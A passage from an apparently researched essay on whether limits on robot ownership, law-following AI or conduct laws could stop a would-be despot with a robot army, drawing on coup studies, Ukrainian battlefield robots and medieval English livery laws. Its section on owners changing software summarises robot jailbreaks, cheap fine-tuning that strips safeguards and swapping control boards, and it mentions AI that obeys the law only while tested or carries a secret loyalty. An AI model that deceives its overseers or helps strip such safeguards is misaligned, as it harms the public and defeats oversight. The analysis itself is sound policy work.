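In *Federalist* No. 46 (1788), James Madison estimated that no country could keep a standing army of more than about one in a hundred of its people, which for the United States meant at most 25,000 or 30,000 men. A militia of nearly half a million armed citizens would oppose them, outnumbering them by about 17 to one. He didn't think guns alone were enough, but the citizens would also have officers chosen from among themselves and state governments they trusted to organise them. His argument is close to Aristotle's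 rule for the king's guard.

Robots undermine Madison's calculation that an armed public would outnumber any army. He assumed an army could include at most one person in a hundred, because its soldiers had to come from the population. An army of robots can grow as large as the factories allow, and an armed public can't grow to match it.

The historical evidence was mixed even before robots, since widespread gun ownership can help whichever side organises first. In 1946, veterans in Athens, Tennessee, took rifles from an armoury and besieged the jail where sheriff's deputies had taken the ballot boxes. The deputies surrendered, and the veterans' candidates took office. This supports the founders' argument, though the veterans were fighting a county political machine and the state never sent in its forces. In Wilmington, North Carolina, in 1898, armed white citizens overthrew an elected city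 government and murdered Black residents. The Small Arms Survey estimated that Yemen had about 53 civilian guns for every 100 people in 2017, second only to the United States, yet the Houthi movement had seized the capital by force in 2014.

The case of Peisistratus also supports both sides. He took Athens although its citizens were armed, but he disarmed them afterwards, which suggests he thought their weapons were dangerous.

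Some political scientists argue that unarmed resistance has a better record than armed resistance. In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2008), Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 and found that 53% of the major nonviolent ones succeeded, against 26% of the violent ones. People may be more likely to take up arms against the most brutal regimes, which could explain part of the gap. Another explanation, which Chenoweth and Stephan offer, is that nonviolent crowds are better at persuading soldiers and police to change sides. Obedient robots would not change sides, so the finding is less reassuring against an automated army than against a human one. Both kinds of resistance would lose an important way of winning, so guns would not necessarily do better.

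### Better shields, and who ends up behind them

Buterin would rather make attacks harder than give everyone the means to attack. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), he argues that developers should favour technologies that make it easier to protect people over those that make it easier to attack them, especially protective technologies that don't depend on a powerful central authority. His examples include secure software and protection against pandemics. He also points to Switzerland, whose mountains helped it stay independent and decentralised. He calls the approach "d/acc", where the *d* can stand for defence, decentralisation or democracy.

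For robot armies, the equivalents would be stronger locks, secure control software, jammers and cheap interceptors. To use invented figures, if a $1,000 device could reliably stop a $13,500 robot, a city could stop 10,000 robots costing $135 million by spending $10 million. It wouldn't need a register of owners or have to identify the plotter in advance. But defence may not stay cheap. Jamming doesn't work against the drones in Ukraine that are controlled through a fibre-optic cable, and it wouldn't stop a robot that needed no operator. Defences that kept a plotter out of the presidential palace would also protect him from the public if he got in.

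Trammell and Patel are more willing to rely on people's ability to do damage. They write that power can come from being "necessary for production" or "sufficient for destruction", and that AI may give more people the second kind, for instance through engineered viruses. They don't want anyone to be able to devastate the world, but they hope that, with some imagination, a society could give people enough destructive power to demand a say, much as people whose jobs no longer keep them fit go to the gym.

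Jan Kulveit replied in a comment on their essay that this power will lose its value. A virus kills people, so the more a state runs on machines, the less a virus threatens it. And if the threat did work, a self-interested state would see its own population as a danger and want fewer people. In their paper, Kulveit and colleagues add that even if people were still willing to revolt, AI surveillance might let the state detect and suppress unrest before it spread.

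Kulveit's reply is hard to answer where a government has already automated its army, its police and most of its economy. It is weaker where the plotter is a private person, who starts without the state's surveillance and has to take over a country where people still run most things. Kulveit doesn't rule out that violence could matter in the short term. An armed public would probably help most in that period, when it could delay a private force until the army arrived. It would help least against a ruler who already commanded the army, and it would become less useful as robots improved.

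## The case for controlling machines and conduct instead of ownership

Wide ownership of robots lets a plotter get hold of more of them, but a cap takes useful machines from people who would never misuse them. Some people think lawmakers could avoid this choice by letting anyone own as many capable robots as they liked, as long as nobody could use them for conquest. The robots might refuse unlawful orders or lack some ability that a conqueror needs. The law would punish owners for arming or deploying a force, but not for owning the machines.

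### Robots that refuse

The best-developed version of this idea is in *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025), which proposes that AI agents should serve their owners only within the law. The paper contrasts such agents with "AI henchmen", which obey the law only when breaking it would hurt their owner. A henchman would refuse to rob a bank if the police were likely to trace the robbery to its owner. That calculation offers no protection against a coup, because an owner who wins will control the police.

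O'Keefe and his co-authors define an agent as software that can do anything an expert can do at a computer. They leave robotics aside because it has advanced more slowly, though they mention that agents might operate military drones. The idea also applies to any robot whose AI can understand its orders.

They don't want AI to obey every law. They are unsure where to draw the line, but care most about the central parts of criminal and constitutional law and about basic tort law, which makes people compensate those they injure. An earlier online version, *Law-Following AI 1*, also limited the idea to a defined set of rules. Strict obedience to every law could itself be oppressive. In *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026), the participants note that people resent perfect enforcement even of laws they approve of, such as traffic laws.

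A law-following robot would refuse its owner's order to storm parliament. It would also refuse to carry out a lawful order by illegal means, such as clearing a building by shooting the people inside. A plotter would therefore avoid plainly illegal orders. He might tell some robots to park trucks across a road, others to wait in a lobby and others to test a building's backup power. Each order would look harmless to a robot that didn't know about the others.

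AI has become much better at legal reasoning. According to the workshop report, GPT-3.5 earned no better than a B in law school exams in 2022, while OpenAI's later model o3 earned several A+ grades. But an exam question supplies the relevant facts, while the robot in the lobby may have only the information its owner has given it.

When the law is unclear, O'Keefe and colleagues find it more appealing for an AI to predict how a court would rule than to rely on its own reading. An AI that relied on its own reading might reach eccentric conclusions and act on them in thousands of places at once. The prediction would have to ignore the chance of bribing the judge, hiding evidence or getting a pardon, since none of these makes an act legal. Predicting rulings works less well for governments, because many of the rules that bind them are unlikely ever to reach a court.

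A despot in office could also change the law instead of breaking it. An American president can issue legal interpretations that bind the executive branch, and O'Keefe and his co-authors leave open whether Congress could require government AI to refuse to follow them. They also worry that a single district judge might change how every law-following AI in the country behaves, so they suggest that panels of judges chosen at random from around the country hear such disputes first.

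These proposals assume that the courts and the legislature are still independent. In March 1933 the Reichstag passed the Enabling Act, which let Hitler's cabinet make laws without parliament. The Communist deputies were under arrest or in hiding, and stormtroopers stood in the building during the vote. A law-following AI might have treated the act as void because of how it passed, or it might have carried out every decree that followed.

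O'Keefe and his co-authors quote *AI 2027*, a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo and others, which suggests that military AI could stay out of a genuine constitutional crisis and leave it to human troops. That might help the plotter, because Davidson estimates that a tenth of the army may be enough if the rest stands by.

O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, want officials to verify that agents will obey the law before trusting them with government power. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), a critical evaluation of the proposal, warns that an AI might obey the law while being tested and stop once oversight weakens. An AI deliberately built with a secret loyalty would pose the same problem.

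### What AI developers' own rules say

Some AI developers have written rules that go beyond the law. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) tells Anthropic's Claude models to refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. It compares this to a soldier refusing to fire on peaceful protesters, and aims for Claude's refusals to provide some of the same protection.

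Claude is supposed to judge whether power is legitimate by considering whether someone gained it by a fair process, whether courts, elections or the press can hold him to account, and whether he acts openly. It can support such checks even when the law does not require them. This partly answers the problem of a despot who rewrites the law, but it gives a private company a say in which governments deserve obedience. A company that can train its models to distrust a president's decrees could also train them to distrust a fair election result. O'Keefe and his co-authors prefer the law as a standard because elected legislatures make it and courts can settle what it means.

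On the other hand, a purely legal standard can have gaps even before a despot changes the law. Forethought imagines a company whose managers reject ethical limits on an AI engineer because those limits would slow the work. The AI then follows any instruction that isn't illegal, which might include building a secret loyalty into the next model. Forethought therefore recommends a specific rule against helping to create secret loyalties, as well as a general rule to follow the law.

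Other companies' rules differ. The September 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* rules out using the company's models for mass surveillance or to erode participation in civic processes. Google loosened its published principles in February 2025 by dropping a pledge not to design AI for weapons.

These rules may not cover the models that matter most. *Claude's Constitution* applies to general-access models, and Anthropic acknowledges that some of its specialised models don't fully fit it. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, a law review essay, points out that the constitution does not govern the version of Claude deployed to the US military. In February 2026 Anthropic was in a dispute over whether the military could use its models for "all lawful purposes". Under that standard, what the AI may do would depend largely on a government's own reading of the law.

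### Giving people a restricted version

A designer can leave a dangerous ability out of a machine instead of relying on the machine's judgement. K. Eric Drexler made this case in *Engines of Creation* (1986), a book about assemblers, hypothetical machines that would build things molecule by molecule. An unrestricted assembler could make weapons, or copies of itself that multiplied out of control. So that people could still use the technology, Drexler proposed limited assemblers, which could make useful goods but not weapons or unrestricted assemblers. He also described sealed laboratories in which people could experiment by remote control. Information could leave the laboratory, but breaking the seal would destroy the contents.

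The closest equivalent in robotics might be a robot that can cook, clean and carry but can't assemble another robot. This limit would stop most owners from evading a cap by having their robots build more. Robot factories would still need machines without it, so officials would have to watch the factories.

Designers can also leave a function in a machine but lock it. From the early 1960s, the United States put permissive action links on nuclear weapons based with its NATO allies. These locks prevent a crew from arming a weapon without a code that someone else holds. An ally's pilots could train with the bomb but couldn't use it on their own. Similarly, a robot could work freely by itself but need codes from two independent bodies to join a coordinated group of more than, say, 50 robots. Large warehouses would need standing permission for groups of that size, so a plotter might try to get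 the codes by running a warehouse.

Another method is to make a machine work only in certain places. A chip can exchange signals with a server whose location is known, and the signals' travel time sets an upper limit on how far away the chip can be. For years DJI, the largest drone maker, used software to keep its drones away from airports and other sensitive sites, although some sellers offered modifications that removed the restriction. In January 2025 DJI replaced these barriers in the United States with warnings that pilots can dismiss. So unless the law requires a built-in limit, it may last only as long as the maker wants to keep it.

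### RAND's plan for hijacked robots

Vermeer and colleagues at RAND apply this sort of restriction to robots in the most detail. Their main concern is hijacking, and in their worst cases the hijackers launch a coordinated attack. Robots, vehicles and drones carry explosives to the hundreds of oil and gas tanks around the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach, while driverless vehicles and locomotives block the roads and railways. About a million people live or work in the area, and the ports handle a third of the country's container shipping.

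The proposed countermeasures form a pyramid. The bottom layer is safe design, so that a broken robot moves out of the way and stops. The middle layer is security against hackers and people who tamper with the machine. The top layer is law, including liability for manufacturers, mandatory standards and bans on the most dangerous combinations of abilities.

Proposed controls include limits on a robot's speed and strength, receivers that keep it away from sensitive sites, and a safe way to shut it down by radio. It would receive software updates only by wire, at an authorised charging station. It would also have only the hardware and software its job requires, since a hacked vacuum cleaner can do far less harm than a hacked humanoid.

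They worry most about robots that combine high mobility, dexterous hands and enough onboard computing power to run human-level AI. They suggest that governments might ban these robots in some sensitive places or regulate them carefully, but they would ban armed versions for all civilian uses. They also say that governments could forbid civilian robots from carrying weapons at all, and might need to ban large autonomous drones that could do great damage by crashing.

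They find that few, if any, broad restrictions on robots' abilities would have no economic cost, because the hands that let a robot repair a pump also let it sabotage one. They therefore prefer restrictions that depend on where a robot works, and they want new institutions to weigh the costs before robots become common. They also worry that strict rules could weaken American manufacturers and leave the country dependent on Chinese ones, which would bring other security risks.

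A would-be despot who owns his robots is a different problem from a hijacker, and some of RAND's measures would help him while others could hinder him. Secure communications would help him, because he is the authorised controller and they would stop the police from taking over his machines. A shutdown signal or a keep-away receiver would hinder him if somebody else controlled it. Charging stations would also hinder him if the maker or a regulator, rather than the owner, authorised them.

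RAND's plan also conflicts with law-following AI. One of its example policies would ban human-level AI from robots' control systems and have them use narrow AI built for navigation and particular tasks. A robot whose AI can only navigate to a doorway can't assess whether occupying the building is legal. A more capable AI elsewhere could check orders before they reached the robots, but then a plotter would need to bypass only that system.

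### What the police could prove, and when

Rules on conduct forbid certain uses of machines. The obvious model is laws against private militias, which forbid groups of people to drill or act as soldiers. Conduct rules leave most owners alone, and they also cover people who rent or hijack robots, which limits on ownership do not. The table compares conduct rules with a cap of ten robots.

| Rule | What police must prove | Earliest point at which it applies | Main weakness |
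|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on ownership | He has more than ten robots | The eleventh robot | Shows nothing about his purpose |
| Ban on arming | He fitted weapons, or kept them ready to fit | When he brings robots and weapons together | He can wait until the last week |
| Ban on drilling | His robots practised acting as a force | The first rehearsal | He can rehearse in a computer simulation |
| Ban on deployment | His robots used or threatened force | The attack | He may already have won |
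| Ban on removing safeguards | He altered the software or locks | The first altered robot | Repairs and research can look similar |

Suppose a plotter needs 10,000 robots, buys 500 a month and will be ready after 20 months. If the authorities need six months to stop him, they must notice him breaking a law by the 14th month. He breaks the cap on his first day, but if he waits until the 20th month to arm the robots, he breaks a ban on arming them too late for the authorities to stop him. The police might move much faster against armed robots than against a paperwork offence, but by then the robots could fight back.

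Drilling should come earlier, since a sensible commander would test a force before attacking with it. But engineers can train a robot's software in simulation and copy it to every machine, so 10,000 robots could learn to clear a building while still in their crates. The plotter would still want some real tests, but these might need only a few dozen robots hidden behind a wall.

The police often catch plots early by charging people with conspiracy, but conspiracy requires an agreement between people, so the charge would not cover a plotter who gives orders only to machines. The American crime of seditious conspiracy, for instance, applies only to "two or more persons". Treason has a similar gap, because in 1807 the Supreme Court held that levying war against the United States requires an actual assembly of men. A legislature that relied on conduct rules would need a new offence of preparing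 an armed robot force, and prosecutors would have to prove the intent of one person who had told nobody about the plan.

They couldn't easily avoid this problem by looking at what the AI intended. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) warns that legal ideas such as intent don't apply straightforwardly to AI, and that existing laws may permit actions that are harmless when a person does them but damaging at a machine's speed or scale. For example, one man studying the entrances to a ministry may be a tourist, but 5,000 robots mapping every ministry in one morning could be preparation for a coup.

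According to the workshop report, the law of war mostly regulates how people use weapons, not how they design them, but it bans some weapons, such as biological ones, because no one could use them without harming civilians indiscriminately. The report suggests that rules on design make most sense where rules on use can't ensure compliance. A coup fits that description better than most crimes, since the person who breaks the rule may end up controlling the courts.

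A cap and a conduct rule can support each other. The cap gives officials an early reason to visit anyone who exceeds it, and they can then look for evidence of arming or drilling to distinguish a plotter from a careless farmer. A requirement to register large fleets could give officials the same reason to visit without a cap, and the farmer could keep his robots.

### An owner who changes the software

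If the plotter already owns 10,000 robots, all with law-following AI, and nobody limits how many he may have, his easiest option is to trick them. In *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots* (2024), Alexander Robey and colleagues used prompts to get around the safeguards of three robotic systems, including a four-legged Unitree robot, and succeeded with every harmful task they tried. Prompts that work on one robot may work on all its copies, though the maker can release an update once it learns of them.

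He could also retrain the AI. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, removed the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten training examples for less than $0.20. They used OpenAI's own retraining service, so the company could have refused the job or closed the account, which nobody could have done if the model had been on the plotter's own computer.

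To prevent retraining, a maker could keep the AI on its own servers or build robots that run only software with its digital signature. O'Keefe and his co-authors suggest that chips might similarly run only AI agents that a public or private body had certified as law-following. They compare this to the iPhone, whose hardware lets Apple decide which apps people can install. But an owner with the robot on his workbench has much more time to break such a lock than a hacker working remotely.

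If he can't break the lock, he can replace the whole computer. At an invented price of $500 each, new control boards for 10,000 robots would cost $5 million, less than 4% of the price of that many G1s. At two hours a robot, ten technicians would need about 50 weeks to install them. Any of the technicians might tell others about the work, unless robots did it instead.

At that point the government has to control hardware again. It could require motors that work only with an approved computer, or track sales of control boards and suitable chips. A law could also forbid people to possess AI that isn't law-following, but this too is a possession limit, and it applies to something anyone can copy. O'Keefe and his co-authors list such a ban as one option, but they are most confident about checking government AI before officials deploy it. They are less sure what to require of private owners, and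 warn that strict limits on possessing powerful AI could create risks of their own.

The technical limits would still make the plot harder to hide. A busy farmer might buy an eleventh robot, but there are few innocent reasons to strip the legal safeguards from 5,000 robots. If robots had to report regularly that their software was unaltered, officials could investigate when hundreds belonging to one owner stopped reporting. That would justify a search better than the number of robots alone, though it would require a register linking each robot to its owner.

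These limits work best when the person giving orders can't access the machine's software for long. That is true of most renters and hijackers, and of a general who doesn't command the agency that maintains his robots. It is much less true of a rich owner with engineers and a private workshop, so possession limits remain most useful against him.

If robots depend on their maker's servers or signature, its chief executive could lock every customer's machines and leave his own unlocked, and a head of government could order him to unlock the army's. A legislature could require several independent bodies to sign each update and let each one inspect what it signs. The maker would then need their agreement to change robots already in use, but officials would still have to inspect its factories for robots built without the lock.

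## How large a force would be needed, and could it be hidden?

A cap on ownership can stop a rich man with his own engineers only if he needs far more robots than the cap allows and can't hide them. How many he needs depends mostly on how the army responds to them.

### How a few battalions can take a country

Coups have often needed few soldiers. Forethought notes that some succeeded with "just a few battalions" because the plotters kept other forces from intervening. A battalion usually has between 300 and 1,000 soldiers, so a few battalions would be perhaps 1,000 to 3,000 soldiers. Coups are also not rare. The Institute for Advanced Study's *Are Military Coups Going Out of Style?* reports around 530 coups and coup attempts since 1950, and roughly half of those in the 1970s succeeded.

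Davidson's estimate that a tenth of an army might be enough drew on the political scientist Naunihal Singh's account of coups as contests over expectations. For *Seizing Power*, Singh catalogued every known military coup attempt from 1950 to 2000 and interviewed officers in Ghana who had fought for and against several of them. He rejected two older theories, which the historian Danny Orbach (2017) describes in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*. They treat a coup either as a battle, which the more competent side wins, or as a violent election, which the side with more support wins. Most of the officers told Singh that their politics had little to do with which side they chose. They joined the side they expected to win, which they judged by guessing what other officers would do.

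Suppose, using invented figures, that a colonel would lose 10 points if he joined a coup that failed, because the government would shoot him, and 2 points if he resisted one that succeeded, because the new rulers would dismiss him. If the coup's chance of success is *p*, he should join when 2*p* is greater than 10(1 − *p*), or when *p* is above about 83%. Hardly any plot starts with a chance that high. But if a plotter convinces every colonel that the others have already joined, they will each have reason to join, which can raise the chance above 83% within hours.

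Plotters rush to the broadcasting station because an officer who hears a national broadcast also knows that the other officers have heard it. Good Authority's *anyone planning a coup should read this first* points out that Singh's argument draws on Michael Chwe's work on common knowledge. Singh found that generals are better than junior officers at creating the impression that a coup will succeed, and that coups led by higher-ranking officers are more likely to succeed. In Moscow in 1991, the plotters had more force than Boris Yeltsin's supporters. But Yeltsin's side spread word that soldiers were deserting the coup, and the plotters called off their attack on parliament because they doubted that their troops would obey.

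Singh's evidence has some gaps. Seven of his eight case studies come from Ghana, as Orbach complains, and his data start in 1950. Beth Rabinowitz, in The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, adds that the plotters in Ghana's failed coup of 1967 controlled public messaging, but loyal officers still arrested them.

Orbach's best counterexample is Tokyo in February 1936. Junior officers with more than a thousand soldiers murdered several leaders and occupied large parts of the city centre. The army's leadership wavered until the emperor ordered it to crush the revolt, and by the fourth day the rebel soldiers were deserting. The rebels had enough men to take the centre of a great capital, but not to keep it once the rest of the army had turned against them.

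### Would the army stand aside for an outsider?

We can learn little from coup statistics about a private person with robots. Powell and Thyne (2011), who compiled a standard data set, count an attempt as a coup only if the plotters belong to the state's own elite. Others use broader definitions that include mercenaries.

In Capozza (2026), in *When Coups Win*, the economist models a coup as a problem of coordination among insiders. What counts in his model is having weapons, having the authority to command and being near the seat of power. Extra numbers add nothing by themselves. An outsider's robots would have weapons and might be near the palace, but he would have no authority over any unit of the army. Capozza also argues that plotters strike as soon as their prospects justify the risk of hanging, so the success rate of about one half reflects which plots go ahead. It would be a mistake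 to read it as an outsider's odds. (This is a theoretical model, and nobody has been able to test it on robot armies.)

The colonel also has less reason to join an outsider. An outsider with an obedient robot army doesn't need colonels and may dismiss this one even if he helps. If the colonel expects to lose his post either way, he loses nothing more by resisting, so joining isn't worthwhile for any *p* short of certainty.

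He might still stand aside to save his soldiers' lives. Rabinowitz reports that coups usually involve little bloodshed because officers don't want to sacrifice their men for a lost cause or start a firefight with comrades. Robots would remove the second reason, because soldiers don't see them as comrades. The first would remain if the robots looked likely to win.

Turkey's failed coup of 2016 also offers mixed evidence. The plotters seized a television station, but President Erdogan addressed the nation through an aide's phone and angry crowds surrounded the tanks. Robot tanks might have driven on despite the crowds, but they would then have faced an army whose officers could see that the president was alive and that most of their colleagues had not joined the coup.

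An outsider can avoid much of this by recruiting a general and supplying a few thousand machines to someone who already has authority.

### Seizing a capital, defeating an army, holding a country

If the army doesn't stand aside, the plotter has to beat it, which takes a force about a hundred times larger than he would need if it did. In 2003 a coalition with fewer than 200,000 troops on the ground and complete command of the air defeated Iraq's larger army in about three weeks. In 2022 Russia gathered up to 190,000 troops around Ukraine, by American estimates, and failed to take Kyiv.

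Holding a country can take even more. In *Force Requirements in Stability Operations* (1995), James Quinlivan, a mathematician at RAND, compared past operations. Between one and four police or soldiers per thousand inhabitants were enough where people were generally peaceful, but Britain had about 20 per thousand in Malaya and Northern Ireland. At that ratio, Iraq's 25 million people would have required 500,000 troops. The coalition never had close to that many, and it lost control of much of the country after winning the war.

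| Aim | People needed in the past | Nominees needed if robots replaced them one for one under a cap of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Seize a capital while the army stands aside | 1,000 to 3,000 | 99 to 299 |
| Defeat a national army | Around 200,000, with control of the air | About 20,000 |
| Hold a peaceful country of 10 million | 10,000 to 40,000 | About 1,000 to 4,000 |
| Hold a hostile country of 10 million | 200,000 | About 20,000 |

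These figures are rough, and a robot isn't equivalent to a soldier. A robot that never slept might cover three shifts of guard duty, which would cut the force needed from 200,000 to about 67,000. A ruler might also keep the existing police, as most successful plotters have done, though he would then depend on them. Still, the figures support a cap as a defence against an outsider whom the army opposes, though much less so against anyone the army might tolerate.

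### The robots on sale

Nobody knows exactly how many humanoid robots exist. The research firm Smart Analytics Global counted about 19,100 shipped worldwide in the first half of 2026, according to WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026). Counterpoint Research counted over 22,000, according to The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot* (2026), and IDC counted nearly 25,000, according to Gasgoo's *IDC* (2026). A Chinese industry alliance cited in ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) claims that Chinese companies alone shipped more than 30,000.

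The highest and lowest figures differ by about 11,000 robots. The alliance has an interest in a high count, and the counters may define a humanoid differently, but with a gap that large, an official could not find a secret force of 10,000 in the sales statistics.

He could find it by asking the makers, because an order for 10,000 would exceed what either AgiBot or Unitree shipped to all its customers in those six months. Estimates of AgiBot's shipments range from 8,400 to 9,700 humanoids, or 35% to 44% of the world market, and estimates of Unitree's range from 5,900 to just over 7,000, or about 31%. American makers are much smaller. WAM's *Chinese firms lead global humanoid robot production in 2025* (2026) cites Omdia figures of between 150 and 500 robots each for Tesla, Figure AI and Agility Robotics in 2025, out of about 13,000 worldwide. Such an order will be easier to overlook as the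 market grows. Smart Analytics Global expects half a million shipments by 2030, and 10,000 would be 2% of that.

A rich plotter can already afford to buy robots, at $13,500 for a G1, but running a force costs more than buying it. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid costs $18 an hour, including its purchase price spread over its working life. At that rate, 10,000 robots working around the clock would cost about $1.6 billion a year. The same estimate suggests that mass production could cut the rate to $1 an hour, which would bring the yearly cost under $90 million.

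Unitree says its G1 runs for about two hours on a battery, so keeping 10,000 of them moving for 24 hours would take 120,000 battery changes. Four-legged robots are cheaper (Unitree launched its Go2 at $1,600 in 2023), but the cheapest can carry only a few kilograms. None of these figures shows that a humanoid can fight. Market researchers disagree about what buyers do with humanoids. Smart Analytics Global puts more than 70% in industrial and commercial work, while Counterpoint expects such work to overtake entertainment and research only over the next five years.

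### The robots at war

The ground robots that do fight are mostly remote-controlled vehicles on wheels or tracks. Ukraine's defence ministry counted 31,398 missions in October 2026, more than four times as many as in January, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (2026). The vast majority were supply runs. Units earn points for each successful mission and can spend them on equipment, so they have good reason to log every trip.

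These machines are cheap and many firms can make them. Censor.NET's *UGVs have carried out more than 50,000 evacuation and delivery missions* (2026) gives the cost of one batch of 1,028, which works out at about 474,000 hryvnias (roughly $11,000) each. The army wants 50,000 by the end of the year, and BGR's *Ukrainian Troops Are Getting Tons Of War Robots* (2026) reports that 270 Ukrainian manufacturers make about 550 models. This makes it harder to control armed robots through a few suppliers, although these manufacturers sell to a government at war.

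Ukrainian officers claim that one robot with a machine gun held a position alone for 45 days in 2025. It needed maintenance and reloading every 48 hours (Kirichenko, 2026, *Ukraine's robot army will be crucial in 2026*), so people serviced it about 22 times. In another action, operators used three aerial drones and two robots with machine guns to kill a squad of five Russians (Noone, 2026, *Armed robots are now battling on Ukraine's front line*).

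Larger attacks date back to at least December 2024, when Ukraine sent dozens of ground robots and aerial drones against Russian positions near Lyptsi, according to Ryan (2026) in *Robotic Ground Combat and Future War*. In November 2026, Axe (2026) reported an assault that Russian drones defeated, in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*. Defense Express' *russian Sources Report Large-Scale Ukrainian Ground Robotic Assault Near Lyman* attributes the story to Russian sources, so the details may be wrong.

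Official figures deserve the same caution. Ukraine's defence ministry claims that Ukraine hit more than 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026, but the country's General Staff had counted only 3,213 since 2022 (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*).

Ground robots don't last long against a real army. A Ukrainian commander quoted in *Ukrainian robot commander calls ground robots "Persian elephants"* (Mukhina, 2026) says that robots near Kupiansk once survived 12 to 15 missions but now survive three or four, because of drones and mines. If every robot in Ukraine lasted 3.5 missions, October's missions would have used up about 9,000 robots. Kupiansk may be unusually dangerous, but even at the older survival rate, that month's missions would have used up more than 2,000. A plotter who expected to fight an army would therefore need a factory to keep replacing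 his losses, since a stockpile of 10,000 might not last long.

He would also need people. In July the ministry said trained operators were still needed, according to Censor.NET's *UGVs have completed more than 66,300 missions since beginning of year* (2026). Mechanics have to deal with hundreds of models that use different motors, bolts and connectors. Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to the defence minister, considers communications the hardest problem. Antena 3's *Ucraina pregătește 25.000 de roboți de luptă pe front* explains that a robot stops or becomes uncontrollable when it loses its control channel, and the terrain blocks a ground robot's signal more often than a flying drone's. In one battalion, robots sent to evacuate the wounded failed to reach them in four cases out of five, according to The Week's *Ukraine unleashes killer robots on the battlefield* (2026).

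A coup in a city would be easier in some ways. The plotter could start close to his targets, use the mobile phone network and face few enemy drones in the first hours. But the government could shut that network down, and his operators would then be unable to control their machines.

### What a build-up would give away

Forethought argues that building a serious military force today is hard to hide because it takes many people a long time. Automation would remove the need for most of those people, but it would do less to reduce the materials needed. How easily others could detect the force from its materials depends on the kind of force.

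The amount of ammunition a robot force would need depends on its weapons. The armed robot that BGR describes carries an M2 heavy machine gun, which fires about 500 rounds a minute. If 10,000 such robots each fired for one minute, they would use five million rounds weighing about 600 tonnes. If they instead carried light rifles with 300 rounds each, they would need only about 36 tonnes, which would fit in two lorries. Electricity use is an even weaker clue to a hidden force. If each robot drew 200 watts on average, an invented but plausible figure, 10,000 would use two megawatts, about as much as 1,700 American homes.

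| Sign | What officials might notice | Would automation remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Thousands of operators, mechanics and guards | Almost entirely |
| Test sites | Gunfire, damaged buildings, rehearsals | Partly, since simulation can replace most tests |
| Factories | Large buildings and deliveries of motors and metal | No, though fewer workers could talk about them |
| Batteries | Bulk orders and charging equipment | No |
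| Chips | At least one processor per robot | No |
| Munitions | Guns, explosives and tonnes of cartridges | No, unless his own factories made them |
| Power | A few megawatts | No, but many ordinary businesses use as much |

Most of the remaining signs, such as batteries, chips and motors, also fit an ordinary robotics company. Only weapons and tests show what the robots are for. Forethought therefore wants officials to judge a factory by what it could produce instead of what its owner intends. If a civilian drone plant could switch quickly and discreetly to making military drones, it should already have oversight and safeguards against this.

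Officials can't watch every finished robot. Vermeer and colleagues calculate that the world's robots, including drones and self-driving vehicles, far outnumber the American government's civilian and military staff. Spreading 10,000 cleaning robots across 200 hotels would look normal, but they would be harder to arm and assemble than 10,000 in one warehouse.

### What the plotter lacks today

In late 2026 a billionaire could probably acquire 10,000 robots within a year or so, though their makers would know about it. Guns and explosives would be harder to get in most countries. The biggest obstacle is software, because robots can't yet handle a fight without people steering them. If each robot needed one operator, the plotter would have to recruit 10,000 people willing to attack their own government. A cap on robots adds little protection against a plotter who needs that many recruits.

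The cap would start to matter if one operator could direct 100 robots, because 100 recruits could then run the whole force. If the robots needed no operators, the number of machines might be one of the few remaining limits on a would-be despot, along with restrictions on weapons and the army's resistance.

Better software could also defeat a cap by reducing the number of machines a plotter needs. Suppose 3,000 robots could seize a capital and the cap was ten per owner. The plotter would need 299 nominees to own the rest, and if each had a 1% chance of talking, the plot would have about a 5% chance of staying secret. If each robot became ten times as effective, he would need only 300 robots and 29 nominees, and the chance would rise to about 75%. Lawmakers would have to lower the cap as robots improved, just when farmers and warehouse operators wanted more of them.

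The number of robots one operator can run is therefore worth watching. It will probably rise first in Ukraine, where a shortage of soldiers gives the army a strong reason to increase it.

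## Have states kept private armies down?

A cap on robots would have to last for decades, including under governments that found it a nuisance. No country has tried one, but states have tried for more than 600 years to limit private people's armed followings. Their experience offers some guidance on how long such limits last and what ends them.

### England: a law that kings switched on and off

A lord in late medieval England retained men by paying them fees and giving them his livery, a coat or badge that showed whom they served. They ran his estates, but some also fought his neighbours and frightened juries. From 1390 parliament passed laws that confined livery, and later fees, to a lord's relatives, his permanent household servants and his lawyers. None of these laws banned retainers altogether.

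McKelvie (2012), in *The Legality of Bastard Feudalism*, searched the court records and found 334 cases of illegal livery between 1390 and about 1520, or two to three a year for the whole country. He found none between 1470 and 1476, and suspects a tacit understanding, because Edward IV was preparing to invade France and needed the gentry to raise men. There was another gap from 1480 to 1488, a period that includes the last round of the Wars of the Roses. Henry VII, who won the crown in battle in 1485, enforced the laws much more strictly, and 148 of the cases date from his reign.

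Few offenders paid a fine. Many ignored the charge or bought a pardon, and the king could halt a case by letter. In 1469 Edward IV suspended proceedings against the Earl of Shrewsbury for as long as he pleased, which gave the earl a reason to behave. Two years later he stopped a case against the dukes of Norfolk and Suffolk, who had just helped him regain his throne.

Henry VII used the law against nobles he distrusted. The most famous penalty fell on George Neville, Lord Bergavenny, in 1507. Royal justices had indicted him for illegally retaining 471 men, and his fine came to £70,650, or £5 a man for each of 30 months. That was far more than all his English estates were worth, and McKelvie explains that nobody expected him to pay it. The debt put him at the king's mercy, and Henry barred him from entering Kent, Surrey, Sussex and Hampshire without permission. The Bishop of Ely, from the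 powerful Stanley family, received a fine twice as large.

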